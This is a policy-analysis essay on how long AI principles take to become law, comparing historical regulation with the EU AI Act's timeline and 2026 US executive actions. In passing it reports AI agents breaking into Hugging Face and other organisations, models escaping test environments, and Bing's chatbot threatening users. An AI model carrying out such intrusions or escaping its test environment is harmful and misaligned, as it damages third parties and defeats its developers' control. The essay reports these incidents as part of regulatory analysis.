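AI Impacts compiled a list of warning signs that covers twelve events and rates the harm each one did. In the entries below, the deadliest events did not lead to the strictest laws.

| Event | Harm, as rated | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island reactor accident, 1979 | too small to measure | safety rules that were already tightening became stricter |
| Chernobyl reactor accident, 1986 | catastrophic locally | two treaties, and Italy closed its nuclear plants |
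| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, 1989 | significant locally | Oil Pollution Act of 1990 |
| Dolly the cloned sheep, 1997 | none | growing opposition to genetically modified food in Europe, and a de facto EU moratorium |
| Covid-19, if it came from a laboratory | significant globally | no significant change in policy by 2023 |
| Extreme weather, various years | significant to catastrophic locally | unclear effect on climate policy |

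Dolly hurt nobody and had little to do with modified crops. Covid-19 killed millions of people, but nobody has established that it came from a laboratory, and President Trump restricted federal funding for the riskiest virus research only in May 2025. The list also makes disasters look more effective than they are, because it includes only events that activists used to argue for policies.

A disaster gives legislators a few weeks or months of public attention. If they already have a draft, they have had most of the arguments about definitions, penalties and who will enforce the law. Otherwise, they have to settle these questions before the attention fades. Congress could pass the Steamboat Act of 1852 within weeks of a fire because members had been proposing amendments since 1844. After the sulfanilamide deaths, Congress added a section to a drug bill that was already four years old. The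 Oil Pollution Act became law seventeen months after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, but Congress had been debating oil-spill liability since the 1970s.

Britain was even better prepared in January 2026, when users of Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, were making sexual images of real people. Parliament had already passed an Act that made creating such deepfakes a crime, so the government only had to bring that part into force early. It did so in mid-January, according to IAPP's *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps*.

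Even when a draft bill exists and a scandal creates pressure to act, a law may not follow. In March 2018 the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Congress already had privacy bills before it and has considered many since, but their supporters have never agreed on a text. A scandal makes it harder to oppose a bill, but it does less to resolve disagreements among supporters about what the bill should say.

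### The debate over warning shots

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued in late 2023 that governments would regulate AI substantially even without a "warning shot", the smaller disaster that people worried about AI often hope will persuade governments to act before a larger one. President Biden had just signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain had held an international summit and Congress had held hearings, although AI had done little harm by then. Barnett expected people to keep listening to experts and to notice the risks as systems improved over several years. He thought it 60 to 90% likely that before 2035 the United States would adopt safety rules with sensible tests for deception in the most powerful models. He worried mainly that regulation would be badly designed.

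Elmore (2025) argues in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* that a disaster works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, can recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update. By the time investigators find the cause, many people have settled on another explanation or lost interest. On this view, campaigners have to do the same work of persuasion whether or not a disaster is coming.

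The older cases support Elmore on this point. Sulfanilamide met all three conditions, since doctors could trace the deaths to one product and the remedy, testing drugs before sale, was obvious. Asbestos killed far more people, but so slowly that no single event revealed the cause. Barnett mostly cited evidence of attention, which is a weak guide to binding rules. President Trump revoked the Biden order on his first day in office in January 2025. In a comment on Elmore's essay, Stefan Torges says that ChatGPT set off a flurry of policymaking but that little of it lasted.

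In July 2026 AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Attention came at once, as Barnett would have predicted:

- By 23 July House members had unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*.
- In early September two representatives, one from each party, announced a bill on security standards for AI agents, as Sabin (2026), in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*, reported.
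- Senators from both parties were negotiating a broader safety bill that month. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, passes on reports that what mainly prompted it was a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, another AI developer.
- In October a House Democrat circulated a draft to make it easier to sue AI developers, and a senior Senate Democrat published a framework on catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

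None of these proposals had become law by early October. The break-in met two of Elmore's conditions, because its cause was clear and many people had been warning of such an event. But it did not point to one next step, since a shutdown power, a security standard and a right to sue are different laws with different opponents. Yuqing Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that senators at a hearing on 30 September were split over whether slowing AI would hand China the lead. After less than three months, it is too soon to call the response a failure, since even the drug law of 1938 took longer. A single proposal that both parties support would be a sign that a law could pass quickly.

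### Powers that already exist

A regulator that already has the necessary powers can act without new legislation. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. About two weeks later, the Securities and Exchange Commission asked for comments on rules that the stock exchanges had drafted, and on 10 June the SEC (2010) approved them. The rules required exchanges to pause trading in a share if its price moved 10% or more within five minutes. Exchanges could start applying them the next day, 36 days after the crash.

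The regulators still could not explain the crash when they acted, according to City AM's *SEC approves circuit breaker rules to ease flash crash fears*. They could act anyway because a pause limits the damage whatever the cause, and because exchanges had used market-wide pauses since the late 1980s. The rule was also easy to reverse. It began as a six-month trial, and the New York Stock Exchange started with only five shares, as the Washington Examiner's *SEC puts in new ‘circuit breaker’ rules* (2010) reported. In September the SEC extended the trial from the 500 shares in one major index to the 1,000 in another. The SEC could move quickly because the rule demanded little and did not restrict high-frequency trading itself.

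The responses to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, show the same advantage.

| Who acted | Days after the release | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's data protection authority | 120 | ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data |
| China's internet regulator and other agencies | 258 | new rules on generative AI began to apply |
| The US president | 334 | signed the executive order on AI |
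| EU legislators | 373 | reached a political agreement on the AI Act |

Of these dates, only Italy's marks enforcement, and the European agreement came before enactment. The Italian authority was fast because it used an existing law, the GDPR. OpenAI blocked Italian users and restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. China wrote new rules, but its agencies could issue them without a legislative vote and had already regulated recommendation algorithms and synthetic media.

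Italy's 120 days also exclude the wait for the GDPR, which took effect 38 years after the OECD's privacy guidelines. An existing legal power shortens the lag for a new technology because the long wait for the law is already over. However, regulators can use that power only for what the law covers. The Italian order could protect personal data, but it could not require OpenAI to test whether a model was dangerous.

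Authorities may also leave their powers unused. The US Department of Agriculture, which also served cotton farmers, never used its power to cancel DDT's registration for cotton. In 2026 the European Commission could act against Grok under the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law that requires large platforms to assess and reduce broad "systemic risks" and allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The Commission opened an investigation in January, with no timetable, but DW's *Can the EU take on Musk over AI 'undressing' feature?* (2026) cites a German newspaper report that the Commission president's office had delayed the launch during a tariff dispute with the United States. A forecaster should therefore ask whether an authority has a power and what it could lose by using it.

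### Conditions on funding

In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met to discuss the risks at Asilomar, the conference centre where the 2017 AI principles also originated. They proposed that most of the work resume, with safety precautions matched to the danger. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned this proposal into guidelines that banned a few experiments and set four levels of laboratory containment for the rest. Researchers funded by the agency had to comply. The lag between the Asilomar meeting and these binding rules was sixteen months.

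The scientists had reasons to cooperate. They were a fairly small group, largely depended on the same funder, and knew that Congress might legislate if they did nothing. They also kept the agenda narrow, leaving out biological weapons and paying little attention to commercial uses.

The narrow agenda mattered later because the guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money. In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA, several of which would have covered private laboratories, but Congress passed none of them. Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city that year, but Congress never did the same for the whole country. Consent to research followed a similar course. It became a condition of federal grants in 1966, and sixty years later the requirement still does not cover all privately funded research.

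Funding conditions thus quickly bind the people who need the money but do little about anyone else. The largest AI developers get most of their money from investors and customers, so a condition on research grants would not bind them. A condition in government purchasing contracts would be more likely to, if the government is a customer they cannot afford to lose.

### An industry that wants the rule

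Early American aviation had no federal safety rules, so pilots needed no federal licence and nobody had to inspect their aircraft. Aircraft makers and operators believed that flying would never become a large business until the government set and enforced safety standards. At the industry's urging, President Coolidge appointed a board to study the issue, and Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in May 1926. The Department of Commerce began licensing pilots and certifying aircraft under regulations that took effect at the end of that year.

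The lag for American aviation was seven years, counting from the Paris Convention of 1919, which set out international rules on pilots' licences and airworthiness. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it. Many accounts give the lag as 23 years because they count from the Wright brothers' first flight, but the convention is a better starting point. Seven years is shorter than the lag in any of the seven cases behind the median of 27 years, though it still took that long for a rule the industry itself was asking for.

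The same cause has not produced a general American privacy law, although the technology industry now wants one. The difference is probably what the industry asks for in return. In 1926 the states had little aviation law, so a federal Act took protection away from almost nobody. A federal privacy law on the industry's terms would override stronger state laws, so defenders of those laws resist it. Industry support also shapes the content of a rule. DuPont backed limits on CFCs when it could expect to sell the substitutes. The 1926 Act made one department responsible for both promoting and policing aviation, and Congress did not remove the federal safety regulator's duty to promote aviation until 1996.

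### A narrow rule on a moving bill

"Nudifier" apps use AI to turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. They had existed since at least 2019, but the European Union's AI Act of 2024 did not name them among its prohibited practices. The trigger was a flood of sexualized images from Grok. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, counts about 3 million between 29 December 2025 and 9 January 2026, including 23,000 that probably showed children.

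By then the EU already had a suitable bill in progress, an "omnibus" that the Commission had proposed on 19 November 2025 to simplify the AI Act and postpone some of its duties. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) said in mid-January that they would push for a ban, according to Eunews. But the Commission described the images as illegal under existing law, and the lead MEPs left a ban out of their first draft, according to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*. Other groups in Parliament then took up the ban as an amendment.

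| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since 29 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Parliament's committees, then the full house, back the ban | about 80 to 90 |
| 29 June | Council, representing the governments, approves the final text | 182 |
| 8 July | signature | 191 |
| 24 July | publication | 207 |
| 2 December | ban applies | 338 |

The committees voted 101 to 9 in favour (European Parliament, *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*). *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) gives the dates of the Council's approval and the signature.

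The bill moved fast because of a deadline unrelated to nudifiers. Strict duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and companies and governments wanted them postponed before then. Legislators published the final text nine days before the deadline. The votes to relax one part of the AI Act therefore also passed a new prohibition in another.

The ban was also narrow enough to add without reopening the whole Act. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a company may not market a system meant for making sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual images of children. A general image generator is illegal only if it can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. The ban on non-consensual images does not cover cartoonish pictures. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives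 the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban applied eleven months after the scandal, which is very fast for the EU, but it is still unclear when some countries will enforce it. The week before the ban applied, 81 MEPs complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Belgium's parliament had not set a date to vote on the necessary law.

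Some additions to a bill already moving through the legislature succeed more easily than others. The American drug bill of the 1930s gained the rule on safety tests in a few months, but it also gained the apple growers' clause, which nearly made its supporters abandon it. An addition seems to pass easily when few people will defend the conduct it bans, as with fake nudes of children, and when the bill's original supporters have to give up little to include it. A general duty to keep AI under human control meets neither condition as easily.

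### What lengthens the lag

Courts, missing inspectors and rival proposals delayed rules in the older cases. For AI, demands for more evidence also cause delay. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. It quotes a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should take "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence" about smoking. It places this beside a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a Californian AI safety bill, arguing that the evidence did not justify such precautions.

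Casper and colleagues argue that the available evidence is skewed, though they do not object to evidence itself. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed it but never published an account of what had gone wrong. Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory. Others have never happened before, and a clean record can mislead, as it did when the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up after nine successful flights. The industry also funds or employs many of the researchers. A prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose that five of its seventeen signatories had company ties.

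People who demand better evidence can be right even when their argument resembles tobacco lobbying. Such a demand would have been sound advice before the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976, and Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as one camp. The important question is whether waiting will produce the evidence, which with asbestos happened only after decades.

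Their remedy is to separate two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they do it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Process regulation produces the missing evidence, so uncertainty is a reason to adopt it, even though it may be a reason to postpone substantive regulation. The climate treaties suggest that process rules are also quicker to obtain. Within two years, governments had accepted a binding duty to report emissions, while penalties for missing a target remain unfinished after 34. A forecaster should therefore expect a shorter lag for a duty to test and report on AI systems than for a duty to keep them below some level of risk.

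### The case for waiting

Some lawyers think a long lag is often good. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, describes a cycle, repeated from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then legislate. Dickinson argues that legislators cannot know how a young technology will develop, so their rules soon fit it badly. Large companies have the most to gain from influencing those rules and can use them to keep out competitors. Agencies then find the rules too laborious to update. Dickinson would rely on general law about fraud, contracts and injuries, which judges can extend to new facts one case at a time.

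Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, add that bad statutes stay on the books because businesses organise themselves around them. They mention bills that single out AI models by the computing power used in training. Ordinary models will soon pass such thresholds, so a rule for exceptional systems will cover common ones. They also cite California's flammability standard for furniture, which spread potentially toxic flame retardants across the country. Courts, by contrast, can already ask whether a chatbot's maker published a known falsehood or whether a self-driving car had a defective design. If legislators must act, Dickinson and Frazier want them to use three devices:

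- a sunset clause, under which the rule expires unless the legislature renews it
- a sunrise clause, which keeps the rule from starting until the authority is able to enforce it
- a compulsory review of whether the rule worked.

The Steamboat Act of 1838 partly supports them. Congress wrote it before anyone could explain why boilers burst, and the poor law that resulted stayed in force for fourteen years. But it required too little of owners, as did the first British factory law and the American drug law of 1906. In the cases reviewed here, early laws were more often too weak than too strict.

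The stronger reply is that lawsuits do not work for every kind of harm. A lawsuit normally needs a victim who knows who caused the harm, can prove it and can still benefit from a remedy. Someone hit by a self-driving car can meet those conditions, but asbestos workers could not for decades, and no skin cancer patient could have traced the disease to one maker of CFCs. General law also has gaps. After the Hugging Face break-in, Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, found that existing law might offer no clear answer on making AI companies pay for what their agents do. American computer-crime law was written for people who break in on purpose, and it is uncertain whose purpose counts when an agent acts on its own.

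Dickinson and Frazier answer that temporary statutes can fill such gaps, though they doubt that politicians have the patience to write them. The trading pauses of 2010 suggest that agencies sometimes have that patience. The SEC acted within five weeks, set an expiry date, widened the trial when it seemed to work, and in 2012 approved a different mechanism to replace it. Acting quickly did little damage because the rule was easy to undo. There is therefore a good case for waiting when courts can repair the harm and the statute would be hard to repeal, but a poor one when the harm would be permanent and the rule could be temporary.

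### A checklist for one principle

A forecaster can ask these questions about a single principle in a single jurisdiction. The causes overlap, so shortening the estimated lag separately for each favourable answer would count some of the same effect more than once.

- Can an authority already impose the duty? If so, start from about a decade for a full standard, or from months for an emergency order. Allow more time if the authority also promotes the industry or fears retaliation from abroad.
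- Is there a finished text, and do its supporters agree on it? Several competing bills are a worse sign than one old bill.
- Is another bill moving towards a deadline, and could the duty join it without costing that bill votes?
- Do the people the rule would bind depend on public money? Record those who do not as an unfinished case.
- Do the leading companies want the rule, and whose existing protection would they remove in exchange?
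- Does the principle ask for tests and reports, or for a limit on what people may do? Expect the limit to take longer.
- If a disaster came tomorrow, would the public recognise its cause within days and know which rule to ask for?
- Who could stop the rule after enactment? Look for a likely court challenge, and for an enforcer that still lacks staff or legal authority.

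## How far AI principles have become law in the European Union

Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that regulators around the world have mostly responded to AI with ethics guidelines and recommendations, but the European Union chose binding rules. Its AI Act of 2024 suits the four-date method well because one official text of principles preceded it. The count starts on 8 April 2019, when the European Commission's expert group presented its ethics guidelines. The Act's preamble refers to those guidelines and lists their seven requirements, so the evidence linking the principles to the law goes beyond their resemblance.

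The expert group wrote its seven requirements for developers of every AI system, but the Act regulates only some systems. For others, such as spam filters and video games, the requirements are still voluntary, as they were in 2019. A forecaster should therefore record "AI should be under human oversight" as not yet fully law in the EU, and measure the time to becoming law only for the narrower principle that high-risk AI should be under human oversight.

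### From the guidelines to an amended Act

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the proposal would ban practices with unacceptable risks, set detailed requirements for high-risk systems, and mainly require limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, to identify themselves.

This scheme sorted systems by their intended use, but a large language model has no single intended use. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the Council and the Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose AI models. The finished Act is dated 13 June 2024. The EU published it in its Official Journal on 12 July, and it entered into force on 1 August.

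Two years later, before most of the Act had begun to apply, the EU amended it. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the rules for high-risk systems and added the ban on nudifier apps. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) shows that national ambassadors confirmed a compromise text on 13 May 2026. Parliament voted on 16 June, and its press release *AI Act* (2026) records 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. The Official Journal dates the Council's decision to 29 June and the signature to 8 July. The European Parliamentary Research Service gives the adoption date as 29 May, which can't be right because Parliament had not yet voted, and is probably a slip for 29 June.

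The amendment also relaxed a duty that had applied since February 2025, which required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. Companies now only have to take measures to support such knowledge, and need not guarantee any particular level. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before general enforcement of the Act began, so the stricter duty applied for almost eighteen months without an effective enforcer.

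### Four dates for each duty

The figures in brackets are years since 8 April 2019. Enactment is the date that the Act bears.

| Duty | Statement | Enactment | Application | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the eight practices banned in 2024 | April 2019 | June 2024 (5.2) | February 2025 (5.8) | August 2026 (7.3) |
| Meet the rules for general-purpose models | April 2019 | June 2024 (5.2) | August 2025 (6.3) | August 2026 (7.3) |
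| Disclose the use of AI | April 2019 | June 2024 (5.2) | August 2026 (7.3) | August 2026 (7.3) |
| Human oversight and data quality in high-risk uses, such as hiring | April 2019 | June 2024 (5.2) | December 2027 (8.7) | unfinished |
| Human oversight and data quality in high-risk products, such as medical devices | April 2019 | June 2024 (5.2) | August 2028 (9.3) | unfinished |

Every lag in the table is shorter than ten years, which is the shortest lag among the seven cases used to calculate the 27-year median. For the two high-risk rows, this assumes that the rules start on time and that officials are ready to enforce them.

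The European Commission's *AI Act* lists banned practices including social scoring, harmful manipulation, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and collecting face images indiscriminately from the internet to build recognition databases. These bans match the 2019 principles only loosely, because the expert group's seven requirements describe a trustworthy system and do not forbid any particular use.

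Sources disagree about when the bans became enforceable. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2025, when the chapter on penalties began to apply, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. But nearly all of the chapter on market surveillance, under which authorities check products and investigate companies, began to apply a year later. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* also dates the start of enforcement to August 2026. The table uses the later date because authorities can make little use of a power to fine before they can investigate. Using the earlier date would make the lag 6.3 years.

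The law matches the principles most closely on disclosure. Under the 2019 guidelines, people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and the Act now requires this. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, notes that banks have had to tell customers about their chatbots since August. Companies whose image, sound or text generators were already on the market got four more months, until 2 December 2026, to mark the output as artificial.

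The Act's rules for general-purpose models applied for a year before providers could be fined for breaking them. From August 2025 providers had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", also had to assess and reduce that risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers, calls the supervision during that year very cooperative. The expert group did not single out general-purpose models in 2019, so a forecaster might prefer to start counting later. The rules applied 2.7 years after the release of ChatGPT, and fines became possible after 3.7 years, but that count starts from a trigger event rather than a principle.

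### Why the high-risk rules slipped

The Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms. Training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and a person must be able to overrule or stop the system. A company that sells software for sorting job applications can't tell from this how many older applicants the data should include, or how much time a recruiter needs to check a rejection. Mittelstadt said that agreement on a principle doesn't settle choices like these, and the Act leaves many of them to technical standards.

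European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the Official Journal lists them. A company does not have to follow these standards, but if it does, the law presumes that it complies with the duties they cover. Without a harmonised standard, a company has to interpret the Act itself and defend that interpretation to the authorities.

In May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final, the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and in June 2025 the Commission extended it to August, which they also missed. The first harmonised standard, which covers how a provider organises its quality management, came out in October 2026, three years and five months after the request. The others were still in development.

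Governments were late as well. Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to name its supervisory authorities and choose one of them as its contact point. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports that by March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 countries.

The amendment delayed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, exam scoring and credit scoring by sixteen months, from August 2026 to December 2027. It delayed the rules for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. It also removed machinery from the list of products that the Act regulates directly. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by August 2028.

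### Whether the delay was needed

In the preamble to the amending regulation, the European Union says it postponed the rules because the standards, the official guidance and many national authorities were late. It argues that keeping the old date would have raised costs significantly and put the proper start of the rules at risk. Parliament said it wanted to prevent legal uncertainty. Banks, which use AI to score borrowers, welcomed the extra time.

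The older cases support this view. The Steamboat Act of 1838 failed partly because inspectors had no test to apply, and rules for high-risk AI systems might have failed in the same way without standards or supervisors. The postponement also resembles Dickinson and Frazier's sunrise clause, except that the new dates are fixed whether or not anyone is ready to enforce the rules.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". Raposo thinks that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that most of the changes to it are cosmetic. On this view, companies will face the same excessive duties in 2027 that they would have faced in 2026.

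The amendment was more than "cosmetic". It narrowed the definition of a safety component, so fewer products count as containing high-risk AI. It also lets the Commission remove particular duties where other product laws already give equal protection. But the main requirements for high-risk systems remain, and Raposo is right that postponing them does not make them easier to meet.

People who want strict rules have a different reason to dislike the delay. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. If a provider sells one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model under that exemption, so each month of delay adds to the number of exempt systems. The American drug law of 1938 similarly exempted medicines already on sale. The exemption should matter less for software that developers often rebuild,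 and systems intended for public authorities must comply regardless by August 2030, 11.3 years after the guidelines.

On balance, some delay was justified, because in the spring of 2026 most member states did not have a contact point on the Commission's list. It is less clear whether sixteen months will be enough. The standards bodies are working on several standards at once, so the remaining ones could arrive close together, but the bodies have already missed two deadlines. December 2027 is a reasonable earliest date for these rules, with a real chance of another postponement.

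Standards committees whose work few outsiders can follow will decide much of what "human oversight" means in practice. On 27 November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, asked the Commission to make this work more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). More consultation could improve the standards but might also delay them.

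### What officials have enforced

On 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, test the models and order changes. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

The AI Office also enforces the bans and the disclosure rules for systems built on the provider's own model and for systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities deal with most other systems. The AI Office in Brussels therefore oversees the largest companies, and this may avoid the delays that arose under the GDPR when so many cases went to Ireland.

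The evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Commission was then adding 38 people to monitor AI companies (Fortune, 2026). The AI Office has far fewer companies to monitor than Britain's first factory inspectors had mills, but testing a leading model takes much more work than inspecting a mill.

Enforcement so far has consisted mainly of questions:

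- On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. More than 30 companies received them, and the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).
- By September OpenAI had filed the first serious-incident report since the power to fine began, about a German wiki that had been hijacked. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* adds that the Commission had announced no enforcement step.
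- In October the Commission was looking into how AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside organisations that summer.
- On 5 December Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, relayed a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or in January.

By early December 2026, the Commission had the power to punish a model provider but had not opened a formal case against one. The enforcement date depends on a regulator having the power and means to act, so the lack of a case does not change it. How much difference the power will make in practice is still unclear. The first large GDPR fine came eight months after that law began to apply, and by that standard the AI Office is not yet late.

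The break-ins could also expose a limit of the Act. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and these agents escaped during tests. If the exemption applies, the principle that developers should control dangerous models would become binding only when a model is released.

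The Commission's Grok investigation falls under the Digital Services Act, so it does not count as enforcement of the AI Act (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

### Was AI regulation twice as fast as data protection?

In 2021 Percy and colleagues estimated that AI was moving from principles to regulation about twice as fast as data protection had. For data protection they counted from the OECD guidelines of 1980 to the EU Directive of 1995, and for AI from the OECD principles of 2019 to the Commission's proposal of April 2021. Unlike the Directive, the proposal was not yet law and still needed the approval of Parliament and the Council. These dates give about fifteen years for data protection and two for AI, but Percy and colleagues chose the lower estimate of "twice" to allow for the possibility that the OECD had been late on data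 protection and early on AI.

To compare privacy and AI rules fairly, both timelines should start with the same kind of event and end with the same kind of event. The table counts from the OECD's privacy guidelines of September 1980 and its AI principles of May 2019.

| End of the count | Data protection | AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | 10 years (1990) | 1.9 years (2021) | 5 |
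| Enactment | 15.1 years (1995) | 5.1 years (2024) | 3 |
| General application date | 18.1 years (1998) | 7.2 years (2026) | 2.5 |
| Last high-risk duties apply | 18.1 years (1998) | 9.2 years (2028, planned) | 2 |
| Large fines possible | 37.7 years (2018) | 7.2 years (2026) | 5 |

AI has moved faster than data protection at every stage, and "twice as fast" fits only the slowest end point, which is still in the future. The ratio depends heavily on the starting texts. If data protection starts with the HEW report of 1973 and AI with the British robotics principles of 2010, the time to general application is 25 years for data protection and 16 for AI, a ratio of about one and a half. This is best read as a lower bound, because the robotics principles match the AI Act less closely than the OECD's do.

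AI principles took ten years less to become law than data protection principles did, and about eight years of that difference arose between the OECD text and the Commission's proposal. After the proposal, legislators needed about five years for the Directive, four for the GDPR and three for the AI Act. The Commission had no plan for a common data protection law in 1980, but by 2019 it had appointed the experts who wrote the AI principles, and it is also the body that proposes EU laws. It could also draw on its experience with the GDPR and with product safety rules. The AI case is therefore better evidence of what happens when the body responsible for the principles can also propose legislation than of how long principles generally take to become law.

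Percy and colleagues worried that regulation at this speed might be ineffective. The 2026 postponement partly supports this concern, since the EU enacted duties for high-risk systems before the standards existed. However, legislating slowly does not guarantee effective rules either. The data protection Directive took fifteen years to enact and still allowed penalties too small to matter to the largest companies.

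## How far AI principles have become law elsewhere

EU officials gained the power to enforce the AI Act in August 2026, about seven years after the guidelines behind it were published. The United States still has no comparable federal law, and China has regulated one kind of AI service at a time. The American timelines below start with the OECD's principles of May 2019, which the United States endorsed. The Chinese timelines start in June 2019, when an expert committee set up by the science ministry published eight principles, including fairness, privacy, and safety and controllability.

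### The American order of June 2026 and the withdrawal of two models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, an AI model that was unusually good at hacking. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told agencies to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models".

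Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. A participating developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and would work with officials to choose those partners. Because the public release would come later still, the government could see a model well over a month before the public did. The order provides that nothing in this part authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

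Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* quotes a letter of 12 June in which the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Americans also lost access, presumably because Anthropic could not check every user's nationality. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

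Export controls let the US government stop goods, software and technical knowledge from reaching foreigners. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that the Commerce Department has applied them to encryption tools for decades. It is less clear how well they fit AI models. Tech Policy Press points out that the controls are traditionally based on an item moving from one country to another, whereas a customer in Paris can use a model that never leaves a server in the United States.

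OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners on 26 June, which it said it did at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it.

### Why critics call this licensing

In August, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system for AI models. He concedes in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that no single step does so, but says that together they let the government set the standard a model must meet, choose who gets it early and decide when the public may have it. The action against Anthropic showed other companies what could happen if they refused a request, and OpenAI then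 waited for approval. Writing in October in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, Conner added that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers or whether a developer that joins may share its model with foreign governments (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

Critics on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and AEI calls the result an "ad hoc licensing regime".

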